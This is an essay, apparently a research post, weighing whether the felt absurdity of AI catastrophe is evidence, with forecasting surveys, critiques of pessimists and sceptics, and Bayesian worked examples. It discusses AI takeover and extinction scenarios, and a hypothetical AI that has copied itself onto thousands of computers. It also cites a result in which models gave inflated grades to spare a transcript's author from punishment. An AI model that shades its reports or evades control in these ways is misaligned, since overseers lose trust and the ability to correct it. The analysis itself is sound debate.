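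The figures for severe harm show how much of the disagreement is about timing. Severe harm here includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in people's wellbeing. Pessimists gave it a 35% chance before 2100 and only 4% in the nine centuries after that. Sceptics gave it 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. (These are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly to the totals in the table.)

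Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The sceptics also gave AI a 30% chance of severely harming humanity. People who thought the whole idea absurd would be unlikely to give either answer.

### A slow world or a cleverer species

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to assumptions that aren't specifically about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes it unlikely that humanity will die out within a few decades. The pessimists started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Given these different reference classes, sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would soon be gone, while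 pessimists thought it extraordinary that humans would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

Both sides also argued that the outcome they doubted would require a long chain of events. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and pessimists said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. This kind of argument can produce a low probability of either extinction or survival, depending on which outcome a person treats as the default.

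The debunking argument fairly challenges anyone who merely assumes that change is slow. But the sceptics had read Karnofsky's case that recent growth is very unusual, and they still thought slow change was the better guide.

Slow change cannot be their only reason either. Participants said how their forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which is several times faster than anything people are used to. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise fivefold, but only to 0.5%, still far below the pessimists' 20%. The sceptics' remaining doubt rests on other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the chance that people would notice the danger and respond.

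Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some said it would show that humans could control very powerful AI, since an uncontrolled AI would be unlikely to make people rich.

But people may misjudge how they would react to such events. Pessimists generally said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates that spring because governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Similarly, a sceptic who predicts that 15% economic growth would raise their estimate to 0.5% might raise it much further if that growth happened.

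The researchers in both studies asked participants for probabilities and reasons, but not how absurd a claim had seemed before they thought about it. Someone may give AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance because it seems ridiculous and then look for arguments, or may reach 0.1% by working through the arguments, and the written reasons could be the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record people's first reactions and test whether those reactions predicted their final forecasts better than their views on the arguments did. Even then, results from 22 participants chosen because they disagreed would be weak evidence about sceptics in general.

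### What superforecasters have said since

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In early results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, about halving the gap between the two groups.

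Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The 80% estimate is consistent with the 90% that the sceptics gave in 2023, and it comes from a much larger group that the institute hadn't selected for its views on catastrophe.

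However, the question was about what the panel would say, which can differ from what is true. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report on the panel because the institute had asked people to predict how panellists would answer, then presented the results as ordinary probabilities.

Superforecasters also now expect faster near-term progress than experts do. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts did. They predicted 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and METR measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

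In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered what would persuade them that AI could triple the pace of its own development. They agreed that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many of them already expected that by 2027. AI success on open-ended projects that take people a month would be more informative.

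Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI without becoming pessimistic about it. In the 2026 survey, about 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Someone can expect a positive effect and still worry about a small chance of disaster, so the panel needs separate questions about disaster. It has begun to add them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which includes questions about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

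## The same argument turned against the pessimists

Pessimists say that sceptics find AI catastrophe absurd because of their life experience, and sceptics can explain the pessimists' fear in the same way. The best-known attempt is a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave in Zagreb in October 2016, published online as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it with approval nearly ten years later.

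### Cats, emus and a lazy roommate

Cegłowski begins with arguments about AI itself. He sees no reason in principle to think that humans are anywhere near the limit of intelligence. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. He accepts the pessimists' premise about intelligence but doubts the steps that follow.

Some of his doubts are about power. He argues that Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than any cat but couldn't have talked one into a carrier. An AI on a server would also have to rely on talking, and it might find people as hard to persuade as we find cats. Even force can fail, as when Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. The cat is a poor comparison, because people understand speech and language models learn from what people write. In the persuasion experiments of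 2026, AI beat champion debaters. The emus won, but people have wiped out many other species, often without trying.

Other doubts are about motives. Pessimists often imagine a "paper clip maximizer", an AI that kills everyone because it wants only to turn matter into paper clips. Cegłowski thinks complex minds have complex motives, so such a machine would be more likely to write poems about paper clips. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. The roommate is a fair counterexample to the claim that intelligence always brings ambition. But developers train AI agents to finish tasks, and a company would soon retrain or replace an agent that didn't.

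His best objections are to sudden self-improvement. As he said, AI was advancing in 2016 because engineers fed huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks, and nobody could find a part of such a network to tweak that would make the whole cleverer. But AI can speed up its own development without modifying its own network, by writing code for the engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast, though the forecasters think this is probably an overestimate.

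### The people in funny robes

Cegłowski then argues that people should hesitate to take the pessimists seriously even if they can't answer them. He imagines strangers in robes and beads at the door, who say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity must prepare. After an hour their case seems airtight. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and the listener has every reason from experience to think they are a cult. Taking the inside view means judging their arguments, while taking the outside view means judging them by what they resemble.

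Cegłowski knows he is easily persuaded, which gives him a good reason to distrust the inside view. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home through the forest, and sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that aliens were about to abduct him. Scott Alexander similarly noticed that as a young man he believed each crank history he read, and then believed the rebuttal. If bad arguments convince a person as easily as good ones, being convinced by an argument is almost no evidence that it is right. This applies to being convinced by Cegłowski's arguments too.

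Cegłowski says the pessimists look like a cult too. They expect an apocalypse, say there is no time to lose, and need money. They imagine a machine with the powers of God. He counts four ways they hope to escape death, including having a kind AI rebuild the dead from other people's memories. They cast clever programmers as the heroes who will save the universe, and give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas.

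Such marks are weak evidence against a warning if people with a true warning would have them too. Astronomers who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would also say that humanity's fate was at stake, that there was no time to lose and that they needed money, so these marks have a likelihood ratio close to one. The promise of eternal life is more suspicious, because a real danger from AI doesn't require it and wishful thinking would easily produce it. But that promise counts more against the hope of a friendly superintelligence than against the fear of a hostile one.

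Several of his complaints could be fair, but they have nothing to do with whether the pessimists are right. He dislikes rich men who think they are Batman, and he worries that programmers obsessed with superintelligence will ignore poverty and surveillance. He also objects to multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives, but someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can worry about it without counting future lives.

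Cegłowski's talk opens with a story that counts against the outside view. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, American physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen. The physicists at Los Alamos were clever people in a remote compound who thought their own invention might end the world. Yet Cegłowski calls their question legitimate, and they answered it with a calculation. He points out that they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, while nobody has such laws for minds. This is a serious objection to the pessimists' arguments, but it doesn't depend on whether the pessimists look like a cult.

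### Genies and flying carpets

Alexander replied on 1 April with Slate Star Codex's *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* (2017), a spoof in which the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who died in 1936, answers Cegłowski. Cegłowski had compared superintelligence to a genie that grants wishes too literally. The spoof's Chesterton says that much folklore has come true, since people now fly higher than magic carpets and breathe under water. He thinks Leonardo da Vinci's failure to fly is a reasonable argument that the Wright brothers never will, but that it is mad to argue this from the myth that Daedalus flew.

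The distinction is a good one, because Leonardo's failure was evidence about how hard it is to fly, while the myth of Daedalus was evidence only that people had thought about it. But Alexander chose his examples. His list of tales that came true leaves out those that didn't, such as the potion of eternal youth, so it is as selective as a list of the experts who scoffed at aeroplanes. He has a good case that resembling a fairy tale is no reason to disbelieve something, but it is no reason to believe it either, though the spoof jokingly treats it as one.

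The mock Chesterton argues that a great mind may have narrower motives than an ordinary one, since a dull man enjoys walks, songs and kittens, while Newton cared for little but his work. He answers the charge that fear of AI distracts people from malaria by listing people worried about AI who have given money to fight malaria, including Bill Gates and Alexander himself. (Cegłowski later asked Alexander to make clear that he gives to charity too.) The gifts are a good defence of the pessimists' characters. Alexander doesn't address the problem of being easily persuaded, which is odd, because he had written about it before.

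### Where the fear might come from

Any explanation of the pessimists' fear needs evidence that the proposed cause is at work. That cause must also be one that would produce the fear even if AI were safe.

One candidate is vividness. As Cowen has remarked, destruction is easier to describe than the other things that might happen, and people tend to overestimate how likely a detailed story is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that a break in relations and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

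Pessimists also write vivid stories. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, spends three chapters on a story in which an imaginary AI called Sable kills people with engineered plagues. The story would be just as gripping if AI were harmless, so fear that comes from its details isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Readers can correct for this by asking how likely the ending is without the plagues. Hopeful stories about AI curing every disease have the same weakness, so vividness alone doesn't explain why some people became pessimists and others enthusiasts.

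Fiction is another candidate, with some biographical evidence behind it. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky learned about the Singularity from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Writers invented rebellious machines long before anyone could build one, so the plot would be familiar whether or not real machines were going to rebel. But Szilard had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, and they were later built. Fiction also influences sceptics. Carlsmith laughed at AI risk in 2013 because it reminded him of a film, and people who say the idea sounds like science fiction are reacting to the same stories. Cegłowski thinks the remedy is better science fiction and recommends the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem.

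The evidence is strongest for selection. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to join the field. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier guesses that most people who work on AI safety chose that work in some way because of Yudkowsky. She belongs to the same rationalist movement as Yudkowsky and is worried about superintelligence herself. In the 2022 extinction tournament, a far larger share of the experts than of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup.

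Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument, 50 are convinced and all 50 become AI safety researchers. A survey of the field would then find everyone worried, whether or not the argument was right. It would be more useful to know how many of the 50 changed their minds after years of work, and how many of the other 950 were convinced later. Hinton and Bengio are in the second group, since they spent their careers building neural networks before they became worried. The staff of AI companies are also a selected group, because someone who thinks the work may kill everyone is less likely to apply.

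An explanation of why people hold a belief also has to fit the belief's history. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that Silicon Valley fears superintelligence because it imagines a machine as ruthless as its own companies. Cegłowski uses a similar image of children in a tent frightened by their own shadows. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander objected that the worry didn't originate in Silicon Valley.

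### Guesses inside the forecasts

Pessimists' models also contain a lot of feeling, though pessimists sometimes talk as if only sceptics relied on it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, came out in April 2025, and Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes the scenario's data, appendices and footnotes as "academic ornamentation".

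In *Timelines Forecast*, one of the forecasts behind the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when an AI would be able to do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They defended this by arguing that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

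Their simpler method shows how much the judgement matters. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. At the start of the forecast, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic thought it was doubling about every four and a half months. They then had to guess how long the horizon must be before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half, while Lifland guessed ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

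Lifland's figure is 80 times Jurkovic's, or about 6.3 doublings, which would take 28 months at four and a half months each. That one guess would therefore put their dates for the arrival of superhuman coders more than two years apart, even though they had the same graph and worked on the same project. They also gave large probabilities to the doublings getting faster, which would shrink the gap, but that was a judgement as well.

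The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from rethinking how to model the problem, and less from new evidence about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, noticed that the model's forecast conflicted with his intuition that such automation was at most five years away. He mostly went with the model but still gave his intuition some weight, because he thought an earlier forecast he had made almost entirely by intuition had turned out well.

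In 2026 the forecasters checked the scenario against events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed they had described, which is quite good for a forecast that many people had thought ridiculous. Kokotajlo was also struck that three extrapolations of progress, from coding speed, revenue and time horizons, gave him nearly the same date. However, the three results are less independent than they look, because he chose the parameters for all of them, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

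Sceptics who say that such AI is decades away are guessing too, since nobody has a formula for when a new capability will arrive. The forecasters at least wrote their guesses down as numbers with dates, so anyone can check which were wrong. But their guesses are about when AI will be able to write code, so they don't help much with whether it will kill anyone, which is where pessimists and sceptics disagree most.

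### How reviewers treated *If Anyone Builds It*

Reviewers could easily attack the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for sounding strange. Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%.

Writing in the *New Statesman*, Watkins says that Yudkowsky is not a serious person, calls the movement around him a cult, and argues that he has been writing about death all along. He quotes what Yudkowsky wrote in grief when his brother died at 19, and he borrows Frank Kermode's idea that people imagine apocalypses to give history the shape of a story. An essay for the Social Science Research Council goes further. It treats warnings about AI as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy.

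Watkins's explanation fits Yudkowsky's early career better than his later one. Someone who can't bear death has a strong motive to believe in a friendly superintelligence that will abolish it, and Yudkowsky believed in one and founded his institute in 2000 to build it. He has since called for a halt to the research he once hoped would save everyone from dying. A fear of death might explain both the hope and the despair, but it doesn't explain why he went from one to the other. Watkins says he can't tell whether AI will one day kill us all.

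The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* takes the opposite approach, saying that all that matters about such a book is whether its claim is correct. Two other reviews fall in between. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That demand is only as good as the case for calling the claim extraordinary, though the review also criticises the book's premises. Shariatmadari (2025), in the *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. A failed prediction is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve him.

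Collier's review makes the most damaging argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe, and she thinks this makes sense only if AI leaps from below human level to far above it. Otherwise engineers could learn from the weaker systems that come first. But the book gives the leap two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. It argues at length that modern AI will have alien values because engineers grow it through training instead of designing it, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that engineers would design AI by hand.

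Collier is making a kind of debunking argument, with better evidence than most. If Yudkowsky would have reached the same conclusion about either kind of AI, the facts about modern training can't be why he believes it. He could answer that the danger comes from superintelligence as such, just as an engineer may be sure that a bridge is too long to stand whether it's built of wood or steel. That answer is consistent, but it means the chapters about training add little support for his conclusion. Yudkowsky reportedly replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. Collier disagrees because she can't see how anybody could be so certain of doom without one.

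Other critics gave reasons too. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the matter as open. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* predicts many chances to reduce the danger before superintelligence arrives, and mentions long exchanges with Yudkowsky's colleagues on the subject. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that nobody could prove the book's story wrong. They wrote for the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and begin by saying that critics accuse their work of destroying the world. They therefore have an interest in the book being wrong, but that doesn't refute their argument, just as Yudkowsky's grief doesn't refute his.

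Pessimists explain away their opponents as well. According to Collier, Yudkowsky's institute holds that other AI safety researchers are deluded because they don't want to admit that humanity is doomed. Alexander's review for Astral Codex Ten offers a gentler theory, that people look for a reason to dismiss the danger because it would change everything if it were real, and that would be inconvenient. He says he does this himself with warnings about falling sperm counts and dying insects. The habit has saved people from overreacting to many false alarms, but it also left them unprepared for COVID. He then imagines a sceptic saying that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everybody needs a crusade, and that it would now be inconvenient for him to start another.

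### Whether the two explanations cancel out

If both the sceptics' calm and the pessimists' dread are unreliable, picking a probability somewhere between them is unreliable too, just as averaging two stuck thermometers doesn't give the temperature. Someone who distrusts both still has to look at what AI systems can do, how well people can control them and which base rates apply.

The two explanations also needn't be equally good. How strong each one is depends mainly on how much of a person's view rests on the suspect cause. Someone who laughs at the idea that machines could far outdo people, and has no other argument, is relying on experience of human minds. That experience has already proved a poor guide in chess and mathematics, so the pessimists' explanation is better supported here. It is much weaker against the sceptics in the 2023 study, who expected machines to outperform people and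 had other reasons to doubt extinction.

The sceptics have the better explanation for why someone would be 99% sure of extinction. Nobody can yet test the last steps of the argument, and 99% leaves almost no room for a mistake in them. Vivid stories and years among people who agree could easily account for the extra confidence. A 10% estimate requires much less extra confidence, and many people who hold it disagree with Yudkowsky about how AI will develop, which one wouldn't expect in a cult.

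For both camps, it helps to know whether people change their views when the evidence changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back by years when their new model predicted later ones. On the other side, Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never prove that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reprinted the review, the reviewer added a new result from Anthropic that counted against this objection. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The reviewer reported this even though the models may have been imitating the kindness in human writing without wanting anything.

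## How much weight the feeling should carry

Every belief has causes, and some of them are good reasons, so the debunking argument can't show that felt absurdity is no evidence just by identifying what causes it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory both causes and supports the belief.

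Other causes, which Vavova (2016) calls irrelevant influences, affect what a person believes but have no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Irrelevant Influences* discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. Philosophers often distinguish statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and it disturbed him that this might be only because he had gone to Oxford.

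A lifetime among human minds is more like the baby's name than like Cohen's choice of university, because it provides a sample of minds, and even a narrow sample is some evidence about the rest. So a pessimist can't dismiss the feeling of absurdity just by pointing out that limited experience produced it. The pessimist also has to show that the experience is too limited to support a judgement about superintelligence or extinction.

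### Having no proof that a feeling is reliable

Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the evidence overwhelming and buys a puppy for her grandmother. Then the experimenters email her to say that half the videos contained hidden images that pushed viewers towards a particular reading of the data. They can't say which video she saw.

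She now has a good reason to be less confident. She can't reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been lucky with her video, because that argument relies on her reading of the data, which the email gives her reason to doubt. Someone might have secretly influenced the experimenter too, but she has no evidence that anyone did, so she can carry on as before.

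Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people would have to revise a belief whenever they lacked independent reason to think they were right.

The choice of rule matters for AI because sceptics can't prove that their sense of what is plausible is reliable about superintelligence without relying on that sense somewhere. The strict rule would oblige them to discount it for that reason alone, whereas Vavova's rule requires pessimists to produce evidence that it is unreliable on this kind of subject.

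Under the strict rule, people would have to set aside so much that they would have nothing left to judge with. Vavova describes an imaginary Cohen whose every other belief rests on the disputed distinction. To check the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, and then he couldn't check anything. A sceptic would have the same problem if he had to distrust every judgement that a human brain has formed in a stable world. That would include his judgement of which arguments about AI are good, so he would have no reason to be persuaded by the pessimists' arguments either. The debunking argument works better if it has a narrow target, such as people's immediate sense of how capable a mind could be. The sceptic can then keep using what he knows about computers, factories and governments.

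According to Vavova, White also worried that such rules would lead to doubt about everything, but he concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to trust their own reasoning from the inside. He thought that worries about where a belief came from are really worries about disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that able philosophers at Harvard disagree with him, and a sceptic about AI should be troubled that Hinton and Bengio disagree. Vavova replies that people can share a bias. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, their agreement would be no comfort. By the same reasoning, superintelligence might be possible even if everyone found it absurd.

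Pessimists have some reason to distrust the feeling even without assuming that superintelligence is possible. AI has solved mathematical problems years before informed people expected it to. Their evidence on catastrophe is weaker. People on flood plains often feel safe when they aren't, which shows that a feeling of safety can be wrong, but not how often it is.

It is also hard to know how much to revise. Someone whose bathroom scale reads three kilos too high can subtract three, but someone who knows only that the scale is faulty can't correct the reading. Pessimists think that felt absurdity, if it has any effect, makes a probability estimate too low, but they can't measure the size of the error. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief is a reason to worry but not to give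 up the belief. The sensible response then is to investigate further.

### Starting from how things seem

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) that if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it, unless there is a reason for doubt. He means this to cover perception, memory and intuition, so it would presumably cover the feeling that AI catastrophe is absurd.

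Huemer's main argument is that anyone who rejects this principle will do so because it seems wrong to them. If the way things seem never justified anything, their rejection would be unjustified too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* explains that critics can answer that only some appearances justify belief. A person could then trust her eyes but not her hunches about the year 2100. Huemer says these critics have to explain the relevant difference between the appearances.

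Even if Huemer's principle is right, it doesn't help sceptics much. He thinks even a hasty impression gives a belief a little justification, but that people usually know haste leads to mistakes, and that this knowledge cancels the justification. The feeling of absurdity is by definition a hasty impression, since people have it before they weigh any argument.

The amount of justification may also be tiny. Huemer added the words "some degree" to his principle after the philosopher Michael Tooley pointed out that appearances can be weak and wavering (Oliveira 2017). Tooley also objected, in *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, that the principle justifies too much. David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If it seemed that way to him, the principle justified his belief until someone gave him a reason to doubt it. If it seems obvious to someone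 that AI will kill everyone, the principle justifies that belief in the same way.

### Which hunches deserve trust

Psychologists have a more practical answer to which appearances to trust. Daniel Kahneman spent most of his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates. Gary Klein instead studied experts with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and found that it worked.

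The two men expected to disagree when they worked together on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they agreed about nearly everything. They describe skilled intuition as recognition. A commander notices something about a fire, often without knowing what, and it reminds him of a pattern he has met before. This can work only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues.
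- The person has had a chance to learn those clues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the conditions hold. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions. A trader's hunch about a share fails the first, because the price will already reflect any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein say long-term political forecasts fail it too. They cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did no better at such forecasts than people who simply read newspapers. They also ask readers to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

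People's intuitions about intelligence meet both conditions within the human range. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is quick will find out within weeks whether she was right. But nobody has practised judging minds that beat the best people at nearly everything, because none exist. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often have skill at one task and none at a closely related one. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Likewise, an AI engineer may have a well-trained sense of whether a new model will work, because she soon sees the results, but no such training in judging what machines will never be able to do.

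People can get feedback on shorter-range questions about AI and learn from it. The superforecasters who expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 found out in 2025 that their forecast was ten years too late. Someone who has made and checked many such predictions may have a better sense of what the next models will do, but would still have no practice with superintelligence.

The sense that the world will carry on much as before also comes partly from sound experience. People see every day how slowly offices, laws and habits change, and they are often right to expect a new gadget to take years to catch on. Human extinction is different, because nobody would be left to learn from having wrongly thought it absurd. Each day that humanity survives seems to confirm the feeling, but there would be many such days even if the danger were growing.

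The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if experience in it teaches people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. Feeling safe from extinction doesn't make people safe, but like the doctor's hunches, the feeling is often confirmed by experience that is very weak evidence for it. Pessimists who dread extinction haven't learned that feeling from any better experience.

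### From a feeling to a probability

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance before considering how the idea feels, and then notices that it feels absurd. How far the 5% should fall depends on the feeling's likelihood ratio.

Imagine 2,000 claims, of which 100 are true. If people find 90% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones absurd, then 90 true claims and 1,805 false ones will seem absurd. The chance that an absurd-seeming claim is true is

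90 / (90 + 1,805) ≈ 4.75%

The feeling has made almost no difference. But if people find only 30% of the true claims absurd, and 90% of the false ones, the chance is

30 / (30 + 1,710) ≈ 1.7%

The same calculation works for other starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | If 90% of true claims and 95% of false ones seem absurd | If 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones seem absurd |
|---|---|---|
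| 20% | 19.1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.033% |

Even with the figures in the last column, the feeling is too weak to settle the dispute. To lower a probability from 5% to one in a thousand on the feeling alone, a person would have to find false claims absurd about 53 times as often as true ones. If 95% of false claims seemed absurd, fewer than 2% of true ones could. It is hard to believe that anyone's first reactions are that accurate, since even Szilard found the atomic bomb fantastic when he read about it in a novel.

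A sceptic who counts the feeling of absurdity as evidence against a claim also has to count its absence as evidence for the claim. With the 30% and 90% figures, 70 of the true claims and 190 of the false ones would not seem absurd, so a person who started at 5% and found nothing absurd in AI catastrophe should raise that estimate to 27%. With the 90% and 95% figures, the estimate would rise only to 9.5%. Plenty of people don't find the idea absurd, so the sceptic needs a reason to think his own reactions are a better guide than theirs.

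Researchers could find out which figures are closer to the truth by collecting, say, 200 forecasts about technology in 2030 and asking people whether each one seemed absurd before anyone argued for or against it. Suppose 40 of the forecasts came true. If people had called 12 of those absurd, along with 144 of the 160 that failed, the figures would be 30% and 90%. If they had called 36 of the 40 and 152 of the 160 absurd, the figures would be 90% and 95%. The forecasts would have to include some very unfamiliar ideas, because people who are good at judging next year's phones might still be bad at judging new kinds of minds.

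Researchers can't test the feeling of absurdity against extinction, but they could test it against smaller disasters that had no recent precedent where they happened. They would need surveys or diaries from before each disaster, because hindsight bias would distort what people remembered. An easier experiment would change a fact that ought to matter. One group would read about a dangerous AI that anyone in the building can switch off, and another about one that has copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world. If both groups found the danger equally absurd, their feeling would not reflect how hard the AI is to stop.

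Until someone does this work, Kahneman and Klein's conditions are the best guide. People who get no useful feedback on a subject have little chance to learn to find false claims about it more absurd than true ones. This favours the 90% and 95% figures for both superintelligence and extinction, unless the feeling draws on relevant knowledge from elsewhere.

### Counting the feeling twice

The calculation goes wrong if the starting probability already includes the feeling, because the feeling is then counted twice. Suppose a sceptic would have said 13.6% if the idea hadn't seemed absurd to him. Adjusting for the feeling with the 30% and 90% figures lowers this to 5%. If he then treats 5% as his starting point and adjusts for the feeling again, he ends up at 1.7%.

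The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Richard Foley in which a man makes a similar mistake. He has almost enough evidence to justify a belief. He adopts the belief anyway, then counts the fact that he believes it as the missing evidence.

People can easily count the same evidence twice by accident, because they usually form an estimate and a feeling at the same moment. A sceptic might lower his estimate because humanity has survived for 200,000 years, and then lower it again because extinction feels absurd. If it feels absurd only because humanity has always survived, he has used the same fact twice. This can be convincing because, as Kahneman and Klein explain, people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when the information is poor. Several weak reasons that repeat one another can therefore make people far too sure.

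The safest method is to base the starting probability on something explicit, such as a base rate, and then ask whether the feeling reflects anything the base rate leaves out. Someone whose 5% was a gut estimate should leave it at 5%, because that estimate already includes the feeling. Likewise, a pessimist who says 20% because the future frightens him should not raise it because of the same fear.

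### Ten people with the same background

Many people find AI catastrophe absurd, but their reactions count as separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If ten people judged independently, and each found 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones absurd, their agreement that a claim was absurd would lower its probability from 5% to less than one in a million.

But the debunking argument starts from the observation that people have similar experience. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a shared background makes all ten find the claim absurd whether or not it is true, and that otherwise they judge independently. The probability that all ten find it absurd is then

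- if the claim is true: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.200
- if the claim is false: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.479

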